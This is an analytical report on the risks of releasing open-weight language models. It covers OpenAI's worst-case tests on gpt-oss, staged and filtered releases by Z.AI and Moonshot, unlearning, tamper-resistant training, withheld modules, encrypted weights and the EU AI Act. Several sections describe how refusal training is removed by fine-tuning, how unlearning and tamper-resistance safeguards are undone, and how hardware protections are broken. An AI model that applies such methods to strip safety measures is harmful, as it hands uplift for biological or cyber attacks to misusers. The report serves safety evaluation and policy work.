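In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe OpenAI's tests and point out that the developers of earlier open models, such as Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, estimated harm mainly by how often the released version refused unsafe requests. An attacker can fine-tune that version to stop refusing, and can also train it in the skill the attack needs.

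Tse and colleagues advise developers to estimate the "safety gap", the difference in dangerous ability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them. They cite *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), by Dombrowski and colleagues, as evidence that this gap grows with model size. This is probably because refusal training hides what a model has learned, and a large model has learned more. As a hypothetical example, suppose a small and a large model each complete 2% of a set of dangerous tasks with their safeguards intact. With the safeguards removed, the small model completes 10% and the large one 60%. The gap is 8 percentage points for the small model and 58 for the large one, but they would appear equally safe if tested as released.

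### How OpenAI trained gpt-oss to be dangerous

Wallace and colleagues worked on the larger of the two gpt-oss models, which has 117 billion parameters and fits on a single 80 GB processor, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). They imagined an attacker who had technical skill, good data and millions of dollars' worth of computing power, but could not build such a model from scratch. This assumption is generous, because the attacker's budget could be about as large as the computing cost of the original training run. That run took 2.1 million processor-hours, which would cost $6.3 million at a hypothetical price of $3 an hour.

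The team used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its general abilities. The team also trained a biology version to search the web and to find mistakes in laboratory procedures, the skill in which the model was furthest behind human experts. It trained a computer security version on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions. OpenAI kept both versions private.

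The researchers compared them with OpenAI's closed model o3 and, in biology, also with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", the level in its framework for dangerous abilities at which a model could significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

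### What the tests found

| Test | Expert score | Result for the specially trained gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Long questions on the stages of making a biological threat | 20% | Above the experts, below o3 |
| Practical knowledge that is hard to find in print | 80% | About level with o3, below the experts |
| Correcting published laboratory procedures (ProtocolQA) | 54% | Below the experts and o3 |
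| Correcting unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% | Below the experts and o3, above the other open models |
| Professional-level hacking puzzles | Not measured | 3 points below o3 |
| Attacks on five simulated networks | Not measured | 0% without hints, like every other model tested |

Special training helped most in biology, partly because the model stopped refusing. The released version scored zero on the long questions because it refused to answer them. On four other biology tests, run with the non-profit SecureBio, the specially trained model did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web access.

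The training made little difference on security tasks. The original model had never refused them, so there were no refusals to remove. Most of its failures came from using time poorly, handling tools clumsily and giving up too early, and practice on hacking puzzles did not fix these problems.

An attacker can also try many times. Wallace and colleagues estimated the chance of at least one success in k attempts as

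1 − (1 − p)^(k^α),

where p is the chance of success on one attempt and α measures how far repeated attempts differ from each other. If α is 1, they are independent. If it is 0.5, 100 attempts are worth only ten independent ones, because the model keeps failing for the same reasons. Fitted to the results, the formula gave 367 attempts for a 75% success rate on the professional puzzles. That many attempts may be practical for someone who searches published code for flaws in private, but they would probably expose an intruder on a live network.

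OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the specially trained model did not reach the High level in biology or security. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a little to the biological abilities already available in open models, but would not significantly advance them. OpenAI then published the weights with a usage policy that is as hard to enforce on downloaded copies as Llama's.

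The researchers did not give the rival open models the same harmful training, so they underestimated what an attacker could get from those models and overestimated what gpt-oss would add. That error is on the side of caution. The comparison with the High level could instead understate the risk, because a real attacker might have better data or better software around the model, and OpenAI's security training included no examples of real, previously unknown flaws.

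### What the outside reviewers could change

OpenAI asked SecureBio, METR (a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities) and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review its method. The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 the reviewers had marked urgent. One result was the test on unpublished laboratory procedures, whose answers the model could not have seen online.

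OpenAI rejected three urgent recommendations: to use stronger supporting software in all the tests, to stop using ProtocolQA to decide whether a model had reached High, and to measure how much an open model helps someone who mainly uses closed models and needs it only for questions that closed models refuse. On the third, OpenAI replied that closed models already answered nearly all the test questions, because most of them looked harmless. Such an attacker is still plausible, and a test would need more openly harmful questions to measure how much the open model helps them.

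Of the 22 recommendations, 17 came from METR (2025), which explains that o3 had beaten the experts on three of four biology tests, all but ProtocolQA. The result of a single test could therefore largely determine whether a model counted as High.

The reviewers improved the measurements but did not approve the release. OpenAI limited their recommendations to changes it could make within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether publishing the weights was a good idea.

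### How the comparison has aged

In August 2025 Wallace and colleagues wrote that every model they had tested was well below High in security. About a year later OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical, one level above High. Open models have also passed o3, the earlier point of comparison. In July 2026 CAISI found that GLM-5.2, Z.AI's previous model, had about the same overall ability as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, months after o3. AISI found that open models trail closed ones by 4 to 7 months in security, so a comparison with the best closed model soon goes out of date.

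The added risk from gpt-oss has probably fallen since then, because an attacker can now download a better model. OpenAI's method remains useful, but each new model needs its own test. Wallace and colleagues thought that even small open models might reach OpenAI's High capability threshold if progress continued at a similar pace.

### Marginal risk and many small steps

OpenAI's decision relied heavily on marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond the risk from existing models and other tools. Tse and colleagues take the idea from *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Kapoor and colleagues.

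A model's marginal risk depends on when it is compared with existing models. OpenAI began its assessment by comparing gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528. Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out before OpenAI had finished, and they did about as well on the biology tests, so the marginal risk of gpt-oss fell during the assessment without any change to the model. After OpenAI released gpt-oss, the next developer could count it among the existing models too.

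Each release in a long series can therefore pass the test even if the releases together greatly increase the risk. Suppose a novice has a 1% chance of completing some dangerous task, and each new open model raises that chance by a fifth. The first release adds only 0.2 percentage points, but after twelve releases the chance is 1% × 1.2¹² = 8.9%.

Defenders of open release can reply that society improves its defences between releases. If each release raises the novice's chance by 20% and better defences then cut it by 15%, the net rise is only 2% per release (1.2 × 0.85 = 1.02).

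| Releases | No new defences | Defences cut the chance by 5% each time | Defences cut it by 15% each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 4 | 2.1% | 1.7% | 1.1% |
| 8 | 4.3% | 2.9% | 1.2% |
| 12 | 8.9% | 4.8% | 1.3% |

These figures are invented, but they show that the reply depends on how fast defences improve. It is more convincing for software, which maintainers can sometimes patch within days, than for biology, where a new vaccine takes much longer.

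Defenders can also say that holding back one model achieves little if a competitor publishes an equally capable one a month later. This is a fair point about how much a single developer can prevent, but every developer could make it, so it doesn't show that the combined effect of their releases is acceptable.

Wallace and colleagues warned that developers should also consider absolute risk, because a series of releases that each add a little risk could bring open models to High or Critical. Tse and colleagues recommend reviewing the cumulative trend periodically. One way is to compare each new model with the first in the series. In the example without new defences, a rule that requires a new decision whenever the risk has doubled would apply at the fourth release.

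### What Z.AI found in GLM-5.3

Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. Baptista and Chen of Reuters reported its security scores, and news.baeke.info (2026) gives some security scores for GLM-5.2.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: finding known flaws | Not given | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench: turning flaws into working attacks | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% |
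| ExploitGym: attack tasks completed in two hours | 29 | 105 | 181 |
| ExploitGym: attack tasks completed in six hours | Not given | 130 | 247 |

These are Z.AI's own figures, and nobody had independently verified them when Reuters reported them. The ExploitBench score for GLM-5.2 agrees with the 24% that UK AISI and CAISI measured, which gives some reason to trust the score for GLM-5.3. GLM-5.3 was about as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws but clearly worse at exploiting them.

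Z.AI's model card, *GLM-5.3*, calls the model's security ability "emergent" and reports that it grew faster than the company expected. However, Z.AI deliberately had the model practise finding vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

GLM-5.3 also uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, so all its gains came from later training. GLM-5.2's weights had been public since June, so a capable team elsewhere could have tried similar training before Z.AI announced anything. OpenAI's security training had barely improved gpt-oss, whereas Z.AI's more than doubled its model's ExploitBench score. The difference may come from Z.AI's having more computing power, better data or a stronger starting model. A worst-case test that finds little improvement therefore sets only a lower limit on what a better-equipped team could achieve.

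### What the two-week delay achieved

Z.AI opened access to GLM-5.3 in three steps. First, vetted security partners tested the model in controlled settings, then other users got access through Z.AI's servers, and finally Z.AI released the weights. Z.AI also planned to limit the most sensitive security functions to verified users and to screen risky requests on its servers. But Axios reported that Z.AI acknowledged it could not control how people used or changed the model once the weights were public.

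*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.AI released the 320-billion-parameter model under an MIT licence, which has no list of prohibited uses. The weights take up 160 GB at 4 bits per parameter, so an attacker could fit them on two of the 141 GB processors described earlier, which is far less hardware than Kimi K3 requires.

Partners could use the interval to fix flaws. Z.AI said that its models and Chinese security teams had together found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects. Axios describes more than 1,000 of them as critical or high severity, but news.baeke.info counts 1,097 as medium to high. Before the weights came out, Z.AI had disclosed 53 of the flaws and was withholding details of the other 2,383, as is usual until the software's owners have had time to fix them.

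Some of the 2,383 flaws may already have had patches. If none did, maintainers would have had to fix about 170 a day to finish within two weeks, and users would still have had to install the patches. After publication, anyone could use GLM-5.3 to look for the same flaws. The delay probably helped the partners and some of the affected projects, but it was far too short for everyone else to patch their software.

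What the safety testing achieved is less clear. Tse and colleagues cite the release as a good example and report that Z.AI published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. They do not describe what the partners found, what Z.AI changed, or what result would have stopped the release. Z.AI announced an approximate release date before it finished the evaluations, which suggests it expected to go ahead.

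Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that, to his knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had publicly delayed releasing open weights for safety reasons before. He is not a neutral observer, since Concordia AI later wrote its framework with Z.AI, but the delay set a precedent that other Chinese developers can follow.

A gap between a model's launch and the release of its weights can be useful even if it has no stated safety purpose. UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 and published their results in the eleven days between its launch and the planned release of its weights. The results could inform Moonshot's decision, but neither body had the power to delay the release.

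OpenAI had set a precedent in 2019 with GPT-2, publishing a small version in February, then larger ones, and the largest in November. This gave outsiders nine months to study weaker versions before they had the strongest. Z.AI instead limited who could use its model at the start, but gave those partners the full version. This is better for finding flaws that only the full model can find.

### Green, yellow and red zones

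Tse and colleagues' framework sorts models into three zones. In the green zone, the remaining risk is broadly acceptable for the original model and for modified versions by others, including uncensored ones. The developer can publish the weights with ordinary documentation. In the yellow zone, the risk is tolerable only with extra precautions, such as staging the release or hosting the model while deciding whether to release the weights. A model enters the red zone when it crosses a red line for a danger such as cyber attacks or biological threats. The developer then suspends the release and re-evaluates the model.

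To choose a zone, a developer weighs four things:

- where and how people will use the model
- who might misuse it
- what it can do after modification
- how well society can withstand the harm

A model crosses the threshold when the first three together outweigh the fourth. The framework sets no numerical limit and allows for developers reaching different conclusions about the same model.

The yellow zone is hard to apply to open weights because most of its precautions work only while the developer controls access. A staged release that ends in publication makes sense only if the model has moved into the green zone by then, either because testing showed it to be safer than feared or because defences have improved. GLM-5.3 came out before the framework, but the same reasoning applies. If its abilities justified restrictions on 14 August, Z.AI should be able to explain what had changed two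 weeks later.

The framework also covers how thoroughly to test, drawing on a June 2026 paper in which Paskov and colleagues call for proportional evaluation of open-weight models. It warns against simply reusing tests designed for closed models. Models that exceed the best closed models need the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continued monitoring. Those that match them need standard tests, and those well below need only light ones. On Z.AI's figures, GLM-5.3 would need the most intensive testing for its ability to find flaws but less for its ability to exploit them. A cautious developer would use the higher result to set the level of testing, since an attacker can combine a model that finds flaws with another that exploits them.

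Developers should also repeat their tests after any important change in training or tools. An assessment of GLM-5.2, for example, would have badly underestimated GLM-5.3, even though the two models share a base.

### Thinking Machines' release policy

The American developer Thinking Machines sets out a similar approach in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. At each step it aims to choose the most open form of access that the evidence supports. It may begin with a few users on its own servers, then extend monitored access to the public and eventually publish the weights, though the sequence can stop before publication. Vetted defenders can fine-tune a hosted model to build protective tools, and vetted researchers can study its internal workings.

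Thinking Machines published the weights of its models Inkling and Inkling-Small. Four outside organisations tested them for misuse, harm to vulnerable users, weapons and hacking abilities, and attempts to escape human control. Thinking Machines also trained versions that no longer refused harmful requests, and found that they offered no new help with weapons or hacking compared with existing open models. OpenAI's test went further, because it also trained the model to be as capable as possible in dangerous subjects. Thinking Machines argued that defenders already faced open models at least as strong as its own.

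That is again an argument from marginal risk, though Thinking Machines accepts that a comparison with existing models is not enough by itself. It also considered whether Inkling would be easier to use or customise than its rivals. It has not yet decided what evidence should move a model to the next stage or stop it. Without such conditions, two people could follow the policy in good faith and make opposite decisions.

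The company sells a hosted fine-tuning service called Tinker, so it has a commercial interest in recommending that stage. The recommendation is still reasonable because the provider can monitor customised models and revoke access.

### Downloads for approved users only

Tse and colleagues also mention controlled downloads, in which only approved users receive the weights. A developer could offer several tiers of access, such as hosted access for most customers and downloads for universities and security teams. Recipients can work offline and study the full model, and the developer knows who they are.

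Controlled downloads fail if even one recipient leaks the file, as happened with Meta's LLaMA in 2023. If each recipient has a 0.1% chance of leaking it, whether deliberately or through a break-in, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 5%, with 50 recipients and about 63% with 1,000. Controlled downloads therefore work better for a small group with good security than for the general public.

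The developer could mark each recipient's copy so that it can trace a leak to its source. Tse and colleagues report that people can defeat such marks with some effort. A mark may discourage a careless or dishonest recipient, but the developer still cannot recall a leaked file.

### What each stage can still prevent

| Stage | What the developer can still do | What remains useful after publication |
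|---|---|---|
| Vetted partners use the hosted model | Stop the release, close accounts, change the model | Repaired software, improvements to the weights |
| The public uses it under monitoring | The same, and study real misuse | Knowledge of how people misuse the model |
| Customers fine-tune it on the developer's servers | The same, and delete harmful versions | Defensive tools that customers have built |
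| Approved users download it | Refuse new applicants, try to trace leaks | Recipients' research |
| Anyone downloads it | Warn users, offer a safer version | Nothing further to withhold |

The earlier stages can do good that lasts after the weights are public, if people use them to repair software or build defences. They can also prevent harm if their results lead the developer to cancel the last stage. To make that a real possibility, the developer should decide in advance what would lead it to cancel. For instance, Z.AI could have made publication of GLM-5.3 depend on the share of serious flaws that maintainers had repaired, and published that figure alongside the weights.

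Safeguards trained into a model last after its weights are released only if other people can't easily remove them. Refusal training is easy to remove, so some developers try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the training data instead.

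## Kimi K3.1 Pro and the removal of dangerous knowledge before release

Moonshot tried a version of this approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3. It launched the model on its own servers in late October 2026 and put the weights on Hugging Face on 5 November. Before publishing them, it removed material about hacking from two phases of training. It also trained a version with that material left in. Moonshot reported that this version solved 90.5% of the tasks on a test of finding and exploiting software flaws, while the released version solved 81.0%.

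### What Moonshot took out

K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses about 104 billion at a time, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as a post-trained version of K3. Most of the new work was reinforcement learning in hundreds of subjects, on a much larger scale than before.

As this training grew, the model became steadily better at finding and exploiting flaws. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot traced the improvement to two sources. One was security material in the general data for mid-training, a phase between pretraining and post-training that uses more carefully chosen text. The other was a set of security tasks in the reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both and kept the general programming material.

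The removal did not extend to pretraining, where a model gains most of its knowledge. K3.1 Pro therefore probably retained whatever K3 had learned about security from ordinary web pages and published code.

### Twice as many failures

Moonshot's test uses recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with its usual defences switched on. The model receives the source code, the finished program and a short hint. It has three attempts to achieve arbitrary code execution, which K3 never managed on ExploitBench.

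The released model failed 19.0% of the tasks, twice the other version's 9.5%, but it still solved about nine tasks for every ten that the other version solved. It also did far better than K3, scoring 81.0% to K3's 33.3%.

The published scores suggest that the test is very small. All five match a whole number of tasks out of 21.

| Model | Score | Tasks solved, if there are 21 |
|---|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro with the security material | 90.5% | 19 |
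| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 18 |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| GLM-5.3 | 57.1% | 12 |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |

The scores would also fit a test with 42 or 63 tasks. If there were 21, the number of failures rose from two to four. Two equally good models that each solve 86% of such tasks on average would differ by two or more tasks about half the time. Removing the data probably reduced the model's ability, since it had less practice, but these scores are weak evidence of how much. The improvement over K3, ten tasks out of 21, is much too large to be due to chance.

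Moonshot says it aims not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*. The company says K3.1 Pro meets this aim because it is weaker than closed models that have been public for at least three months. But the public gets those closed models with safeguards on, so an open model can be behind the frontier and still give an unverified user more cyber capability than any hosted model would.

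For that user, the better comparison is with other open models. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another open model, scored slightly higher on this test than the released K3.1 Pro. Before the removal, K3.1 Pro had scored slightly higher than V4.1-Flash. The release may therefore add little risk, but only because open models already pose considerable risk. In October the security company CrowdStrike reported that hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries, according to Ding and Anderson in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*.

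K3.1 Pro also did well on ExploitBench. IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* lists it at 74.7%, compared with 83.0% for Claude Fable 5.1, 91.0% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 100% for GPT-6 Astra. UK AISI and CAISI had measured K3 at 32% in July. Colville's *Closing in on Mythos 5* puts K3.1 Pro only a few points below Mythos 5 on a key benchmark, which fits the 78.0% that Z.AI reported for Mythos 5 on ExploitBench. An open model thus came close to Mythos 5 about five months after Mythos 5 was released, even though the open model's developer had tried to hold this ability back.

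### What outsiders can check

Moonshot measured the effect of the removal itself and announced the figures in a launch post. It has published no technical report on the model, and no independent test of K3.1 Pro's security skills has appeared. Anyone with enough processors can now test the released weights, but only Moonshot can test the version trained with the security material, so outsiders cannot verify the difference between the two. Moonshot could make the comparison more convincing by publishing the number of tasks, the results of repeated runs and both versions' scores on ordinary programming.

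The last of these would show what honest users lost from the removal. Moonshot reports that the released model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a programming test, just behind Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. The model also ranked first among open-weight models, and 13th overall, on Agent Arena, an outside ranking that drew on more than 17,500 real sessions with K3.1 Pro. These results show that K3.1 Pro is a strong general model, but the unfiltered version might have been stronger.

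Other Chinese developers have taken similar steps. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and that Alibaba launched its latest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. In October, China's Ministry of Commerce proposed a ban on exporting AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure or government networks, along with possible limits on offering "world-leading" language models abroad. Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro about a week later. It could hardly have changed two phases of training in that time, but it may have known about the proposal in advance.

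### Why missing knowledge should be harder to restore

Uncensored versions are easy to make because a model trained to refuse still has the relevant knowledge in its weights. If a developer filters a subject out of the training data, the model has much less knowledge to recover. Anyone who wants to restore the ability has to train the model on the subject, which requires suitable text, computing power and enough expertise to tell whether the text is right.

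O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on the same text after filtering out material related to biological threats.

The filter worked in two stages. A program first searched every document for terms from a list of specialised biological vocabulary. If a document contained enough of them, a classifier judged whether it was about a dangerous subject. The search took little computation, and most documents never reached the slower classifier, so filtering added less than 1% to the computation used for training.

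The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge through adversarial fine-tuning, further training meant to undo a safeguard. The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. In each step, the program adjusts the weights after processing a small batch of text. In earlier work, safeguards added after training had rarely lasted more than a few dozen steps. The filtered models lasted more than ten times as long as the models in this study that had such safeguards. The researchers found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

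Computing power was not what made the restoration difficult. The number of calculations needed to train a model is roughly

6 × parameters × tokens,

which gives 6 × 6.9 billion × 300 million, or about 1.2 × 10¹⁹. A modern AI processor that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second would finish in about nine hours. Collecting the text is harder, because 300 million tokens are about 225 million words, or more than 2,000 long books on a narrow subject. A state laboratory might have such a collection, while a lone novice probably would not.

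The study measured knowledge with questions that stand in for dangerous information, so a low score does not prove that a model would be useless to an attacker. The models were also small. K3.1 Pro has about 400 times as many parameters, and a model that large may be able to infer some of the missing information from related subjects in its training data.

Anthropic published a similar experiment in the same month. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, used classifiers to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and then trained models from scratch on what was left. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test of this knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed about a third of what the model knew beyond chance:

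(33.7 − 30.8) ÷ (33.7 − 25) ≈ 33%.

Scores on ordinary tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming hardly changed. For a company that hosts its models, cutting dangerous knowledge by a third is a useful addition to its classifiers and account monitoring. A developer that publishes its weights has no other safeguard, so it would want the larger effect that O'Brien and colleagues achieved.

### Knowledge that the user supplies

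O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information if it was included in the request, as it would be if the model had a search tool. Filtering had removed facts about certain subjects but left the models able to read and reason.

This weakness grows with the amount of text a model can take in. K3.1 Pro accepts about a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, so a user could supply several textbooks with a question. The user still has to find the right documents, which a novice may not know how to do, but removing the knowledge from the model does little to hinder an expert who already has them.

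A hosted model can screen both the request and any documents that come with it. When a model runs on a private machine, protection has to come from outside the model, for example from journals and databases that control access to the most dangerous methods. O'Brien and colleagues found in tests that safeguards added after training worked better than filtering the training data when the information was supplied with the request, and they recommend combining the two.

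### Programming overlaps with hacking more than biology does with weapons

Filtering works best when the dangerous knowledge is specialised and honest users rarely need it. Parts of biology nearly meet both conditions. A model can explain vaccination, help a student with genetics or summarise a clinical trial without having been trained on detailed methods for making a virus spread more easily. Those methods appear in a fairly small number of papers, and a filter can search for these papers by their vocabulary.

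Other parts of biology are harder to separate. A virologist working on a vaccine may need to know which genes make a virus dangerous in order to remove them, as in the orthopoxvirus research that Anthropic's classifiers let through. A filter has to keep or discard the papers on these genes without any information about who will ask about them or why.

In programming, the overlap is much greater. A programmer has to understand how a program can write past the end of its memory in order to prevent it, and an attacker starts from the same understanding. Writing exploits also takes patience, skill with software tools and the ability to learn from failed attempts, all of which a model can learn from ordinary programming tasks. Moonshot could remove every document labelled as security from the training data and still leave a model with most of what an attacker needs.

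This probably explains much of the difference between the two sets of results. Another cause is timing. O'Brien and colleagues filtered the data before training their models, while Moonshot started with K3, which had already finished pretraining. Nobody has published a test of filtering hacking material from the pretraining data of a model of K3's size, so it is unclear how much more Moonshot could have removed by starting earlier. A strict enough filter would also remove material that programmers need to write secure code.

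Filtering also weakens the model for every user. A developer can switch off a classifier for a hospital's security team, but it cannot restore missing knowledge for one user of a downloaded model. Moonshot argues that open models help organisations check their own software, including old programs that are rarely reviewed for security, but these organisations get the weaker model too. Moonshot could offer the stronger version on its own servers to defenders it has vetted, as Anthropic does with Mythos.

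### Retraining by somebody with data and computing power

Anyone who has the weights can try to restore the knowledge the developer left out. In security, much of the material they need is public, because defenders publish flaws and exercises to teach one another. Later training can also add a lot, as Z.AI showed when it turned GLM-5.2 into GLM-5.3.

In Moonshot's comparison, the version that kept the security material started from the same K3 weights and scored 90.5%. Another team would not have Moonshot's exact data or training tasks, but it would know that such material helps, and it could start with a model that already scores 81.0%.

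The size of K3.1 Pro limits who could do this. Fine-tuning needs much more memory than running a model, which at this size rules out most amateurs but not a state agency or a well-funded company. But as with uncensored versions, once someone published a fine-tuned copy, others would not need to do the fine-tuning themselves.

Filtering is therefore most useful against people who lack expertise and money, and in subjects where the relevant text is hard to obtain. Novices interested in biological weapons fit this description better than professional hackers do.

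### Unlearning and tamper-resistant training

Filtering has to happen before or during training, and repeating the pretraining of a large model is very expensive. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to remove knowledge from a finished model, an approach called unlearning. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan et al., 2024) introduced a widely used method, which trains the model to push its internal calculations towards random values on dangerous text while keeping them as they were on ordinary text.

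In the first results, the accuracy of Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, on questions related to biological weapons fell from 63.7% to 31.2%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Its accuracy on a broad test of general knowledge fell by only about one percentage point.

But the knowledge was still in the model, which had mostly lost access to it. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) recovered most of the hazardous abilities by fine-tuning on as few as ten examples, far less than the 300 million tokens used against O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models. A test that only asks the finished model questions cannot show whether knowledge is gone or just hard to reach.

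Tamper-resistant training tries to prepare a model for such fine-tuning. The developer repeatedly simulates an attack during training, checks how much of the dangerous ability comes back, and adjusts the original weights so that less of it will return next time. In simplified form, training lowers the sum

L(θ) + λ × D(θ′),

where θ stands for the model's weights and θ′ for the weights after a simulated attack. L measures errors on ordinary tasks, D measures how much dangerous ability the attack restores, and λ sets how much the developer cares about the second compared with the first.

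Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) developed a method of this kind in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They reported that its safeguards could withstand thousands of steps of fine-tuning, which seemed to offer open-weight developers lasting protection. Later that year, *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, by Qi, Wei and colleagues, repeated the tests under slightly different conditions, and the protection often failed.

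Tamper-resistance training is weak because a developer can simulate only some of the ways in which people might fine-tune a model, and the model learns to resist those. An attacker can keep trying others in private until one works. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper et al., 2026) concludes that many tamper-resistance methods still fail after only a little fine-tuning.

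These methods may still deter a casual user, and they cost much less than training a new model. But a developer should not rely on them to justify releasing a model whose full abilities would be too dangerous. A worst-case test like the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss is a fairer measure of how well such a safeguard works.

### Modules withheld at release

A developer could also train the dangerous knowledge into a separate part of the model and leave that part out of the public download. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) describe one way to do this in *Beyond Data Filtering*. They reserve some of the model's parameters for a chosen subject. When the model trains on a document labelled with that subject, only the reserved parameters change. After training, the developer sets them to zero and publishes the rest.

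Reserving parameters has an advantage over filtering when the labels contain mistakes. Suppose a filter catches 95% of a billion tokens about a dangerous subject. The model still learns from the other 50 million. With reserved parameters, some of the knowledge in the missed documents also ends up in the reserved part, because it already specialises in the subject, and the developer removes that knowledge too.

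Shilov and colleagues tested the method on a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, using it to remove knowledge of biology. Restoring that knowledge took about seven times as many fine-tuning steps as after a standard form of unlearning. K3.1 Pro is about 11,000 times larger, so the result shows that the idea can work but is little evidence of how well it would work on a frontier model.

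K3.1 Pro is a mixture of experts, a modular design in which different groups of parameters handle different pieces of text. Ordinary training does not sort knowledge into these groups by subject, so Moonshot could not have made the model safe by deleting one of them.

A withheld module would let a developer serve two groups with a single training run. The public would download the model without the module, and vetted defenders could use the complete model on the developer's servers. The developer would have to guard the module as closely as a closed model's weights, because anyone who stole it could add it to the public copy and have the complete model. Programming would remain a difficult case, because so much of what an attacker needs belongs in the public model.

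### Encrypted weights and hardware locks

The methods described so far try to make the published file safe to own. Encryption would instead let people have the file without being able to read or change it. The weights would stay encrypted on disk, and a processor would decrypt them only inside a protected area, after proving to the developer that it was running approved software. That software could include a classifier that the user could not remove.

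This kind of protection, known in the industry as confidential computing, already works on current AI processors. In *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024) ran models of up to 70 billion parameters this way, and typical requests took less than 7% longer, so speed is not a serious obstacle, at least at that size.

The protection is less certain to hold against the machine's owner. Cloud firms sell confidential computing mainly to reassure customers that the firms' own staff cannot read their data, and those staff work in guarded buildings for a company that wants to protect its reputation. The protection on a downloaded model would have to withstand attacks by someone with the processor at home and unlimited time. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Chuang and colleagues defeated the protections of several current server processors using physical access and less than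 $1,000 of equipment. If one person extracts the weights, they can publish an unprotected copy.

A hardware lock goes further and ties the weights to particular chips. *Hardware-Assisted Intellectual Property Protection of Deep Learning Models* (Chakraborty et al., 2020) describes networks trained to give accurate answers only on a chip that holds a secret key, and tests them on small image classification tasks. Nobody has shown that this works on a large language model whose weights many people hold and have reason to unlock.

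Another method, homomorphic encryption, lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. It would not depend on the security of the chip, but it is extremely slow. In *Secure Transformer Inference Made Non-interactive* (2024), Zhang and colleagues needed about 37 seconds to process a short text with BERT, a language model of about 110 million parameters, and they encrypted only the user's text. If the weights were encrypted, the answer would be too, so the user would have to ask the holder of the key to decrypt it. The developer would then be involved in every request, much as it is with a hosted model.

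Locked weights would also lack some of the benefits of open ones. A hospital could keep its patients' data on its own machines, but researchers could not study how the model works, and customers could fine-tune it only in ways the developer had approved. If the chip had to renew its permission every month, the developer could withdraw a model that turned out to be dangerous, but the hospital would depend on the developer for every renewal.

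## The EU AI Act and the dispute over legal limits on open weights

No developer has yet shown a reliable way to publish a highly capable model and keep control over its use, so some decisions fall to governments. The European Union has the most detailed law, the AI Act, which has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. The European Commission has been able to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026. The United States has no equivalent law. In July 2026, reports that US officials were considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models set off a public dispute within the AI industry.

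### What the Act requires of open-weight models

The duties fall on a model's provider, normally the company that develops it and offers it in the EU under its own name. The duties also apply to companies based outside the EU, and uploading weights to a public site for download in the EU counts as offering the model there. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider must keep technical documentation for the authorities, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

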